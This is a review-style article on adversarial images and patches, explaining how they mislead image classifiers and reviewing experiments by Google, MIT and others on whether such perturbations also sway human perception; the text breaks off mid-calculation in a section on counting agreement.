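# Human and neural network susceptibility to adversarial images, patches and camouflage

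## What adversarial examples and patches are, and how people are tested on them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are altered photographs. In one, a person still sees a panda, but an image classifier (a model that puts one label on a whole picture) labels it a gibbon. Printed patterns and unusual paint can mislead a camera system in a similar way. Some weapon and surveillance systems rely on such models and have a person check the output before anyone acts on it, so it matters whether a deception works on the model, the person or both.

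The idea predates modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it back to at least 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could defeat the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to photographs that caused AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, to label them "ostrich". Some of their altered images also fooled other networks, even networks trained on different images. This is called transfer, which means that an adversarial example works against a model or person other than the one it was computed on. When they tested their small digit-reading models on examples computed on another model, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the panda example a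 year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, along with an explanation that many introductions still start from.

### From pixels to a label, and back

A classifier typically receives a colour photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. It outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, and the most probable class becomes the label. Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. The list of classes usually has no entry for "none of these", so even pure static gets a label. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, mentions a network that confidently classified roughly 70% of random noise images as horses.

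During training, a program computes a gradient for each of the model's internal parameters, which is the amount by which the score of the correct class would rise if that parameter rose slightly. It then changes every parameter a little in the direction that raises the score and goes on to the next image. Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) points out that an attacker can leave the parameters alone, do the same calculation for every pixel, and slightly change the image instead.

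Written out, the attacker starts from an image X, picks a target class, and looks for an altered image X′ that

minimises −log P(target class | X′), with |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The penalty −log P, where P is the probability the classifier gives the target class, is about 4.6 when P is 1% and 0.01 when P is 99%. The perturbation size ε is the most that any pixel value may change, on a scale of 0 to 255 unless stated otherwise. This limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change every value in the picture by the full ε.

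Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, ran the search in repeated steps. At each step, they computed the gradient of the penalty for every pixel value, kept only its sign, and moved the value by 2 in the direction that lowers the penalty. If a value ended up more than ε from its original, they set it back to that limit. The difference between the final picture and the original is the adversarial perturbation.

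Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a shortcut that takes a single step of size ε. GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier they targeted, labelled the original photograph "panda" with about 60% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99%. No pixel value changed by more than about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The change was too small to survive in an ordinary image file and existed only in the finer-grained numbers that went into the network. Goodfellow explains that the published "before" and "after" pandas are the same picture in 8-bit form.

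### Why tiny changes add up

The 2014 explanation begins with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To raise the score, an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Karpathy's post gives an example with ten inputs and weights of plus or minus 1. The score starts at −3, which corresponds to a probability of 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 10 × 0.5 = 5, which brings the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

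Half a unit is a large move when the inputs are themselves numbers like 2 or −4. A photograph has far more inputs, so each can move far less. Take 150,528 of them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose every weight has a size of only 0.001. The attacker shifts each input by 2/255, two steps on the usual scale, always in the worst direction:

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

Now make shifts of exactly the same size but toss a coin for each direction. The pluses and minuses mostly cancel. The expected change is zero, and the typical change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

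√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003

The two alterations change each pixel by equally large amounts, but the aimed one moves the score 388 times as far as the coin-toss one. If the usual S-shaped curve converts the score to a probability and the picture started at 50%, the coin-toss version moves it to 50.1% and the aimed version to about 76%. Quadrupling the change in each pixel to 8/255 brings the aimed version to 99%.

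Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this gap in actual networks. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, 51% were still labeled correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. So a model's accuracy on noisy images is a poor guide to how well it resists an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close to linear because designers build them from linear parts that are easy to train. Their main evidence was that a one-step attack, which is exact only for a linear model, made a digit-reading network misread 89.4% of altered digits (with ε at 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1). When they added such examples to the training, the figure fell to 17.9%. A robust classifier is one that has been trained this way, so that small perturbations change its answer less often.

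Researchers still disagree about how much linearity explains adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, more than a decade after their discovery. One of their objections to the linear account is that an attack is stronger when it takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, than when it takes one big step. In a linear model, the gradient would never change, so the extra steps would not strengthen the attack.

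Their own proposal is geometric. Starting from noise, they produced images that a network assigns to one class with high confidence, then measured how many independent directions those images vary in. The number was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ImageNet network, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. If a class's region spreads in nearly every direction, it passes close to any picture, so a small change is enough to move the picture into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better, which fits the proposal but doesn't show causation. The figure of 20 is weaker evidence about human vision because it comes from photographs in a dataset. People also recognise a cat in a drawing or under light static, so the true number for humans is probably higher. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, which requires only that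 a model respond roughly linearly over very short distances.

### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. An untargeted attack may be enough to hide a tank, since any label except "tank" will do, but making a truck pass for an ambulance requires a targeted one. Targeted attacks are more useful in experiments on people, because the experimenter can predict a specific mistake and check whether people make it.

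The gradient search needs the model's parameters. An attack that uses access to the target's internal workings is called a white-box attack, and one without that access is a black-box attack. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters. A black-box attacker who can submit pictures and see the model's answers can still search by trial and error, and according to NIST recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it, and rely on them transferring to the target. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses this to explain why hiding the gradient is a poor defence, since the model still gets the same pictures wrong and the substitute helps the attacker find them.

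Researchers cannot compute gradients through a human brain, so they compute adversarial examples on neural networks and hope the images will also fool people. Attacking several networks at once can improve the chances, because an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

These attacks assume that the attacker can edit every pixel of the image file, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do. An adversarial patch is a visible, printable pattern that covers part of a scene and makes a model misread it. The designer can change the colours inside the patch by any amount but changes nothing outside it. The designer still follows the gradient to find the pattern, but over many viewpoints, so that the patch keeps working when the camera moves. A well-known patch from 2017 causes classifiers to label a scene "toaster", and Elsayed and colleagues remark that it looks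 somewhat like a toaster to people too. Researchers have also made eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Many real camera systems use detectors, which are models that find and label objects in a scene. Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the pattern has to defeat many overlapping candidate boxes of different sizes.

### What counts as a mistake

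OpenAI defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The definition doesn't require the manipulation to be hard to see, so it covers the plainly visible toaster patch, and it sets no condition on how people judge the input. Elsayed and colleagues insist on both points, because if an adversarial example had to be a picture on which people and models disagree, no picture could be adversarial for people and an experiment on the question would be pointless. They give the example of a model that judges whether a number is prime, whose designers want the right answer rather than whatever a hurried person says.

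The correct label is harder to determine for photographs. Elsayed and colleagues keep the label that people gave the clean photograph, assuming that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows. This assumption is safe for the panda but becomes less safe as ε grows. If a photograph of a cat is altered so much that it shows a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct. People who can look for as long as they like judge whether the assumption holds. As Elsayed and colleagues concede, showing that these people are fooled therefore requires another way to determine what the picture shows.

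Looser usage is still common. NIST describes adversarial images as ones that people still recognise correctly, which is true of most of them, but research on whether these images affect people can't assume it. Goodfellow once argued that people are clearly immune, because if brains made the same errors as networks, adversarial images would transfer to people and work as optical illusions, which they visibly don't. But a long look at the panda image could reveal only a complete failure to recognise it, and would miss a slight bias towards "gibbon". Goodfellow later joined the team that tested for such a bias and reported one in 2018.

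### How to measure a slight pull

When people are asked what an altered cat photograph shows, nearly all of them say "cat", which hides any slight lean towards "dog". Experimenters can detect that lean with a forced choice, a test in which the participant must pick one of the offered answers. With two answers, guessing gives a chance rate of 50%, so a reliable departure from 50% means that something is influencing the choice. Detecting a small departure requires many answers, because luck alone typically shifts the result by about five percentage points with 100 independent answers, and by about one point with 2,500.

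A test may offer only wrong answers. For example, Elsayed and colleagues might perturb a photograph of an airplane towards "dog" and then ask whether it shows a cat or a dog. Neither answer is correct, so the test measures how often people choose "dog" rather than how accurate they are. If the perturbation has no effect on them, they should choose "dog" half the time. Such a test cannot establish that anyone saw a dog, because participants may see an airplane with a strange texture and still have to press a button. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) raise a related worry about choices that do include the right answer, which is that participants cannot report that the picture looks like some third thing.

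Experimenters also commonly limit viewing time. They show an image for a fraction of a second and then cover it with a mask, so that people make errors. If people scored close to 100%, a small drop in accuracy would not show up. The mask stops the visual system from continuing to process the image after it disappears. In the 2018 experiment, the mask was a sequence of ten high-contrast random patterns, each shown for 20 milliseconds.

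A second, more speculative reason for showing images only briefly is that it may make the brain's processing more like a network's. Signals in the brain's visual areas run both up from the eye and back down from higher areas, whereas in most of the networks tested they run only one way. Researchers believe that a very short view leaves less time for the feedback. The results therefore apply only to brief views and give no error rate for an analyst who has a minute to study a still image on a screen, which is why Veerabadran and colleagues also ran comparisons without a time limit.

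Another control addresses the possibility that people make more mistakes simply because any pattern laid over a photograph can spoil it. The experimenter turns the same perturbation upside down and adds it to the same picture. The flipped version has the same range of pixel changes and the same overall texture, but it no longer lines up with the objects in the photograph. In the tests by Elsayed and colleagues, upright perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that had not been used to create them, while flipped ones changed those networks' answers on at most about 1.5% of images. If people make more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, the amount of noise cannot be the reason.

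Veerabadran and colleagues point out a remaining problem with the flipped control: an upright perturbation may happen to cover the very edges or markings that people need, while a flipped one may miss them. The upright perturbation would then cause more errors without drawing anyone towards the target class. This objection applies less to the airplane test, because hiding part of an airplane gives people no obvious reason to choose "dog" over "cat". In their own later experiments, they flipped the perturbation from left to right. This is a stricter control because the two sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than its top and bottom do.

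## Google's experiments with altered images shown for 63 milliseconds and without a time limit

Researchers at Google ran the two main studies of whether adversarial perturbations make people more likely to give the same wrong answers as networks. In the 2018 study, people saw altered photographs for 63 milliseconds. In the 2023 study, they could look for as long as they liked, and the alterations were much smaller. In both studies, people's answers shifted slightly towards those the perturbations were designed to produce.

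### Sixty-three milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people, who sat in a dimly lit room 61 centimetres from a screen with a high refresh rate. The photographs came from ImageNet, whose classes include many dog breeds that most people can't name, so the researchers merged its narrow classes into six familiar ones. They paired these as cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage, and used one pair per session. In each trial, the participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen. A photograph about 15 centimetres square then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by the masks. The participant pressed one of two buttons to say, for example, "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

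The researchers made the perturbations by running the gradient search on the average score of ten networks. They also put a simulated retina in front of the networks. The human eye sees fine detail only in roughly the central five degrees of its view, and the photographs spanned 14 degrees. A fine pattern near the edge of a picture could therefore influence a network but be invisible to a person looking at the centre. The simulated retina blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre, based on measurements of the macaque visual system and the participant's distance from the screen. Patterns erased by the blur could not affect the networks, so the search favoured patterns that people could in principle see.

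The perturbation size was ε = 32, an eighth of the full range of pixel values. People could notice a change of that size, but the researchers judged it too small to change what someone with time to look would see in the picture. They kept only the adversarial images that fooled all ten networks, then tested them on two more networks, one of which had been trained on adversarial examples. According to slides by Elsayed and colleagues, these two networks correctly classified 99% of the clean cat and dog photographs, but only 9% and 6% of the adversarial ones.

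Each session mixed four kinds of picture:

- Clean photographs.
- Adversarial ones, such as a cat perturbed towards "dog".
- Flipped ones, which had the same perturbation turned upside down.
- "False" ones, which showed something outside the pair, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog", so that neither button was right. Here the researchers raised ε to 40 and accepted images that fooled at least seven of the ten networks.

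They also removed photographs that people could sort by colour alone. Pets on large green lawns, for example, were nearly always dogs.

In the false condition, people chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs. This bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It is the study's best evidence that the perturbations pushed people toward a particular class, because a perturbation that only degraded the image would have left the choice at 50%.

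When the right answer was available, people made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on clean or flipped ones. The table shows how many people followed this pattern and the attack's success rate against the two networks not used to create the images.

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped pictures | Success against the two unseen networks |
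|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87%, 89% |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85%, 87% |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57%, 74% |

If adversarial and clean pictures were equally hard, each person would be about as likely to do worse on one as on the other, and luck would produce a count of 29 or more out of 35 less than once in 10,000 tries. But that comparison doesn't show whether the changes pulled people toward a particular answer or just damaged the picture. The comparison with flipped pictures is more informative, but its count is weaker evidence because luck would produce 22 or more out of 35 about 9% of the time. The researchers' case therefore depends on averages over all the trials. These show a clear difference between adversarial and flipped pictures for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001, meaning luck would produce so large a difference less than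 once in 1,000 tries) and a borderline one for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). These averages give more weight to someone who completed 950 trials than to someone who completed 140.

Response times loosely fit the idea of a pull. In the false condition, people answered fastest for the pair with the strongest lean and slowest for the pair with the weakest. Elsayed and colleagues report a perfect inverse correlation, but it rests on only three averages. The lean there was statistically significant among the fastest third of answers but not the slowest. In the adversarial condition the pattern reversed, and people tended to answer more slowly than for clean or flipped pictures, although only two comparisons were significant. The researchers suggest that a hint of "dog" in an airplane makes it easier to choose between cat and dog, while a hint of "dog" in a cat competes with the real cat and makes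 people hesitate.

The researchers' most striking picture is a spider that people often took for a snake when it flashed up briefly. They later surveyed 13 participants by email to see how people did with more time, and they list it among the pictures that don't fool people who can look for longer. One hand-picked example can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does suggest what the perturbations were doing. Across their images, the researchers noticed that the attack broke up some edges, sharpened others, changed textures and made use of dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. They did not test which of these changes mattered.

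### What the time limit does to the brain

"Time-limited" refers to how long people could see the picture, though the masks matter as much as the short display. People had far longer to answer, up to 2.2 seconds after the masks ended (2.5 in some sessions).

A brain-recording study, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, gives an idea of how much a mask reduces accuracy. Participants saw everyday objects, followed by a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. In the sessions that recorded electrical activity from the scalp, they answered correctly about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one, where chance was 50%. The early mask disrupts recurrent processing, in which signals travel sideways within a visual area or back from higher areas to lower ones. With the late mask, that processing can continue undisturbed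 for more than half a second.

None of the networks in the 2018 attack had feedback connections. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that these connections probably matter, because their images fooled people only when shown briefly. They offered two explanations. The first is that feedback makes people fundamentally more robust, perhaps by correcting a first impression that the perturbation has distorted. Engineers could then try to build something similar into networks. The second is that people with time to look are still highly vulnerable, but to different images. Feedback might make the brain so unlike a one-way network that adversarial examples no longer transfer from one to the other.

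Looking longer is a real defence against adversarial images if feedback corrects the error. If the images merely fail to transfer, it protects people only until someone computes adversarial examples on a model that resembles the brain more closely.

*Beyond core object recognition* provides separate evidence that feedback helps with difficult pictures. Masks made people significantly worse at recognising partly hidden objects but had no significant effect when the objects were fully visible. AlexNet, a one-way network, matched people on the fully visible objects but did significantly worse than them on the partly hidden ones. The study shows that feedback can fill in missing information, but it used no adversarial images, so it did not test whether feedback can also override misleading information.

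If feedback is the main difference between people and networks, then people who have no time for it should make mistakes on the same pictures as networks do. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested this prediction with masked displays that lasted from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds. People sorted photographs into eight categories, and the researchers compared their mistakes with those of ten networks. Most of the analysis used noisy or blurred photographs, because the networks made too few mistakes on clean ones. The measure of agreement was

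κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. With unrelated mistakes they would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. A κ of 0.4 means that they match on about 81%, and a κ of 1 means that they match on all of them.

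Agreement between people and networks rose as the display got longer but never went above 0.4, a level earlier work had already found with longer displays. This counts against the idea that a brief, masked view makes human vision work something like a one-way network. The result is not conclusive for adversarial images, which Klein and colleagues did not use. They estimate that their set-up left up to about 200 milliseconds for feedback, so they can't entirely rule out feedback.

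Researchers also disagree on how short a display must be for a fair comparison between people and networks. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* used displays of 50 and 200 milliseconds, on the grounds that visual processing is probably still mostly one-way even at 200. If so, the 63-millisecond display was shorter than a fair comparison required, though it was still useful for making people err.

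### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for a slight bias in people's judgments by asking them to compare pictures rather than say what a picture showed. They put two versions of the same photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asked, for example, "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions might show the same omelette, so the omelette itself gave no reason to choose one over the other. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose.

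The researchers ran three experiments of this kind (Experiments 2 to 4), with 389, 396 and 389 participants, who worked online from North America. Each participant completed 104 trials. Eight of these were checks with an obvious answer, such as an ordinary dog next to an ordinary cat, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed them. The values of ε were 2, 4, 8 and 16, well below the 32 used in the earlier study. The researchers used six networks to generate the perturbations. Because participants viewed different screens from different distances and angles, the researchers designed the perturbations to keep working when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted.

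In Experiment 2, the photograph already showed the class named in the question. For example, one version of a cat photograph made the networks more confident in "cat" and the other made them less confident. People can answer this question naturally, but a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture.

Experiment 3 used two altered versions of a photograph that did not show a cat. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" added, and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The noise therefore had the same amount and texture in both versions, but it was not necessarily equally visible against the photograph. In a follow-up test, the versions aimed at the target looked more distorted than the flipped ones, but the researchers found that distortion did not explain people's choices.

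Experiment 4 has the strictest design. People saw two versions of the omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards, say, "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked to choose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the sharper, brighter or more distorted version would choose the picture perturbed towards the category in the question for one question but not the other, averaging exactly 50%. People can score higher only if their answers depend on the question. However, the question hardly makes sense, so people may have interpreted it in different ways.

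In all three experiments, people agreed with the perturbation reliably more often than chance for each of the four targets. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they agreed on roughly 53% to 55% of trials in Experiment 2 and 55% to 57% in Experiments 3 and 4. Agreement rose with ε. At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people agreed on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to create the images agreed on 85.3%. The network's rate was about 18 times as far above the 50% expected from guessing as the human rate was.

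A lean of two percentage points is too small to detect in one person. Each participant had 96 real trials, or 24 at each perturbation size if the sizes were equally common, and chance alone typically shifts a score on 24 trials by about ten points in either direction. Combining all 389 people gives about 9,300 answers per size, which reduces the typical shift to about half a point. The finding is therefore solid for the group, but it can't be used to identify which participants were swayed. Some people were presumably inattentive on some trials, which would pull the average towards 50%, so the true lean may be slightly larger. Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

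The researchers also checked whether the images that affected a network most also affected people most. They tended to, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. An attacker who used a network to choose the most persuasive images for people would therefore do only a little better than chance.

Participants knew from the instructions that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, which might have encouraged some of them to guess what a machine would say. This possibility has been debated at length for stranger-looking images. With perturbations of two levels out of 255, though, participants could see very little that would help them guess.

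### Attention-based and convolutional networks

The researchers then asked which kind of network produces perturbations that work best on people. Convolutional networks, whose design was inspired by the visual system, pass small filters across the picture, so each early step combines only neighbouring pixels. Attention-based networks cut the picture into patches and can directly combine information from any two, however far apart. Their design came from language processing and was not based on the anatomy of the eye or brain. Veerabadran and colleagues based one attack on each type, using two models with the same training data and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

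The researchers repeated the design of Experiment 4 with each type of perturbation separately. People agreed with the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and with the attention-based ones on 52.5%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Experiment 5 compared the two types directly. About 400 people saw two versions of a photograph, one perturbed with each type, both towards the same class at ε = 16, and chose the one that looked more like that class. They chose the attention-based version more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

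The attention-based perturbations contained more edges, which tended to run along the outlines already in the photograph. The more edges a perturbation had than the one it was compared with, the more often people chose it, though the correlation was only 0.16. The attention-based model also relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture when it classified pictures, as people do. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore suggest that its internal representation of images is closer to the human one. A simpler explanation could be that people preferred the picture with clearer lines. Both versions had the same target, so this experiment lacks Experiment 4's safeguard against such a preference. The researchers did check that overall brightness and contrast didn't differ.

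In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues compared a single cat picture made with and without the simulated retina, and suspected that the retina was important for transfer to people. Veerabadran and colleagues later could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. They also found that perturbations from attention-based networks worked at least as well on people as those from convolutional networks, which resemble the brain more. They conclude that similar anatomy can't be the main reason for the overlap between people and networks. They think both are sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural photographs, and that the perturbations exploit some of these.

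The researchers list four likely reasons why people are nevertheless affected so much less than networks. People learn from richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming things, and perceive scenes as separate objects in three dimensions. Their brains also have the feedback connections that dominated the discussion in 2018. For each reason, the researchers cite work in which a comparable change made networks harder to fool, but they did not test any of the four on people.

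### How much independent evidence there is

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper, which used briefly shown images at ε = 32, is the same study published in 2018, not a repeat of it. Both papers report 38 participants overall, with 35 for cats and dogs, 24 for spiders and snakes, and 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The experiment first appeared in 2018, according to the data statement at the end of the later paper. The two papers are therefore not separate evidence for an effect at 63 milliseconds.

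The later paper also estimates the effect's size, putting the error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial pictures than for flipped ones. The standardised effect (Cohen's d) was 0.66, so the two averages differed by about two-thirds of the typical spread in the scores. The test has 91 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to the 35 + 24 + 32 combinations of a person and an image pair rather than the 38 people. Some people therefore contributed two or three results. Results from the same person are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the range suggests.

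In a more important variant, 50 other people, recruited online, sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit. They got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong and 8.9% of the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the effect in the brief experiment may come from perturbations covering up the features people need. The 4.6-point gap is at the low end of the range for brief viewing, so covered features could in principle account for much of that result, though they explain the lean in the false condition less well.

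The variant also casts doubt on both of the 2018 explanations of human robustness, which start from the observation that people with unlimited time are not fooled. In the variant, such people made extra mistakes, and in Experiments 2 to 4 they leaned towards the target at far smaller perturbation sizes. A longer look evidently weakens the perturbation's influence less than one might expect from a mechanism that corrects errors. People with time may see the real object so clearly that the perturbation rarely changes their answer, even though it still affects them slightly. A direct test would compare the same people's responses to the same pictures at 63 milliseconds and without a time limit, but no experiment has yet done this.

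No group outside Google appears to have directly replicated either study. The closest independent test is *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They showed perturbed photographs to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and offered nine animal categories. They limited the total change to the picture rather than the change to each pixel value. Spread evenly, their main limit is about 20 levels per pixel value, which is between the largest value in Google's 2023 experiments and the 32 used in 2018.

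In the MIT experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations computed on an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers and did not move them towards the target class. This doesn't contradict the finding of 52%, because the nine choices included the true category, which would have hidden such a slight bias. But it suggests that the 2018 result may depend on the conditions the Google team chose. The MIT team used one network for each attack, while the Google team used ten. Elsayed and colleagues, of the Google team, had noticed that the dog-like features in their single cat picture faded as they removed networks from the attack. The MIT experiment also left out the mask and gave people three times as long to look.

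The MIT team found much stronger effects with perturbations computed on robust classifiers. The effects were largely the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. If feedback normally corrected this kind of error within a few hundred milliseconds, the effects should have shrunk as viewing time increased.

### From a slight preference to a wrong identification

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for general readers, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Neither picture looked anything like a cat, and people still saw the original object clearly. A figure of 52% therefore means that, when people had no good reason to choose either picture, something too weak for them to notice led them to choose one slightly more often than the other, not that 2% of people saw a cat.

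A person misidentifies an object by giving it the wrong name when the right one is available. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single adversarial images, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The cat and dog test with no time limit comes closest to measuring misidentification. People made about five extra errors per 100 pictures at ε = 32, but they had only two answers to choose from.

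Participants in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) could click "Cannot tell" instead of a class name, because otherwise a lucky guess would look the same as recognition when a perturbation had destroyed most of the information. Neither Google study describes such an option. Many of the people comparing omelettes might well have used it, given how arbitrary the choices felt.

The brief experiment is just as unlike the work of an operator who checks a camera system's output. Klein and colleagues give 200 milliseconds as a lower bound for how long the eyes typically rest on one point, so a 63-millisecond display lasts less than a third of a single glance. Their own participants, choosing from eight categories, were right about 40% of the time at 17 milliseconds and about 95% of the time on clean photographs at 267 milliseconds. Even a hurried operator looks for longer than 63 milliseconds,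 and no mask cuts the look short. The operator also has to decide whether the picture shows a tank, not which of two almost identical pictures looks more like one.

Veerabadran and colleagues worry more about large audiences than about individual experts. They warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person can still be reliable across a population, and that software can produce the altered images automatically and on a very large scale. If a million people each made one choice like those in Experiment 4 at ε = 2, about 520,000 would choose the target picture, compared with 500,000 without the perturbation. But participants in that experiment chose between two versions of the same photograph, with nothing else to guide them. A voter or shopper usually has other reasons for choosing, and nobody has measured how much of the two-percentage-point effect would remain in that case.

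The perturbations in these experiments targeted only visible categories such as "cat" and "truck". In 2018, the Google team raised the possibility that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether perturbations can target such impressions.

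## Whether people can guess the machine's wrong answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a machine's answers, whereas participants in Google's experiments gave their own answers about altered pictures. People guessed better than chance, even on patterns that earlier researchers had called unrecognisable. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own. They disagreed about what the result meant, concluding that the agreement between people and machines was weak and depended on which pictures and answers the experimenter chose.

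### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what it sees in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants then guessed what the machine had called each of the pictures that had produced such answers. The experiments were online, with 200 people in most of them and 400 in the last.

Five of the eight experiments used fooling images, pictures that show nothing in particular but that a classifier confidently labels as a familiar object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made them in 2015 with an evolutionary program that randomly changes pictures and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. One version of the program builds pictures from regular, often repeating shapes, producing colourful collages of lines and blobs. One of these, labelled "baseball", has red cross-hatching that resembles stitching. Another version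 changes individual pixels, and its pictures look like television static.

The other three experiments used pictures of real things:

- Handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, which a digit-reading network misread.
- Photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner. One such patch turned a subway train into a "milk can".
- Computer-rendered 3D objects, such as an orange with a surface texture that made a classifier label it a power drill from several angles.

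In the table, "people above chance" is the share of participants who matched the machine more often than guessing would predict, by any margin, and "images above chance" is the same measure for images. Zhou and Firestone reported both columns but gave the average agreement only for the first experiment. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the averages for the other experiments from the open data.

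| Pictures and task | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 collages, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% | 94% |
| 48 collages, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% | 71% |
| 48 collages, all 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 88% | 79% |
| 48 collages, all 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 8 static images, pick the one that fits a label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% | 100% |
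| 100 altered digits, nine other digits | 11% | 16% | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a corner patch, two labels | 50% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| 106 3D objects, two labels | 50% | 60% | 83% | 78% |

In the first experiment, someone deciding whether a golden blob was a "bagel" or a "pinwheel" could succeed on colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a harder test, in which the alternative to "bagel" was the network's second choice, "pretzel". Agreement with the network fell from 74% to 62%. This was still above the 50% expected by chance, which they took as evidence that people notice deeper features than colour. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network usually put more than 99% of its confidence in its first choice. That left less than 1% for the other 999 labels, so its second choice was not necessarily the alternative people would find most tempting.

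The "What is this?" version didn't ask participants to think about a machine, yet agreement hardly changed. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's own judgments tend to match the machine's. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, points out that people in the other experiments may instead have ignored the machine and picked whatever the picture looked like to them. The experiments can't distinguish between these two readings.

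The same post found that "8" was by far the most common answer in the digit test, whatever the machine had answered. If the machine's answers were evenly spread, this habit would not raise the average, because it helps on pictures the machine called 8 but hurts on the others. But it suggests that people were mostly responding to something other than what misled the network. In the photograph test, agreement was high because some of the corner patches contain what looks like a tiny version of the target, such as a milk jug, and people recognised it.

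### Two ways to count agreement

The figure of 88% in the third row is easy to misread. Each person labelled 48 pictures from a list of 48 labels, so guessing would produce one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a blindfolded group would do under this rule. About 26.4% would get two or more matches by luck and 37.2% would get exactly one, so the rule would count

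26.4% + ½ × 37.2% = 45%

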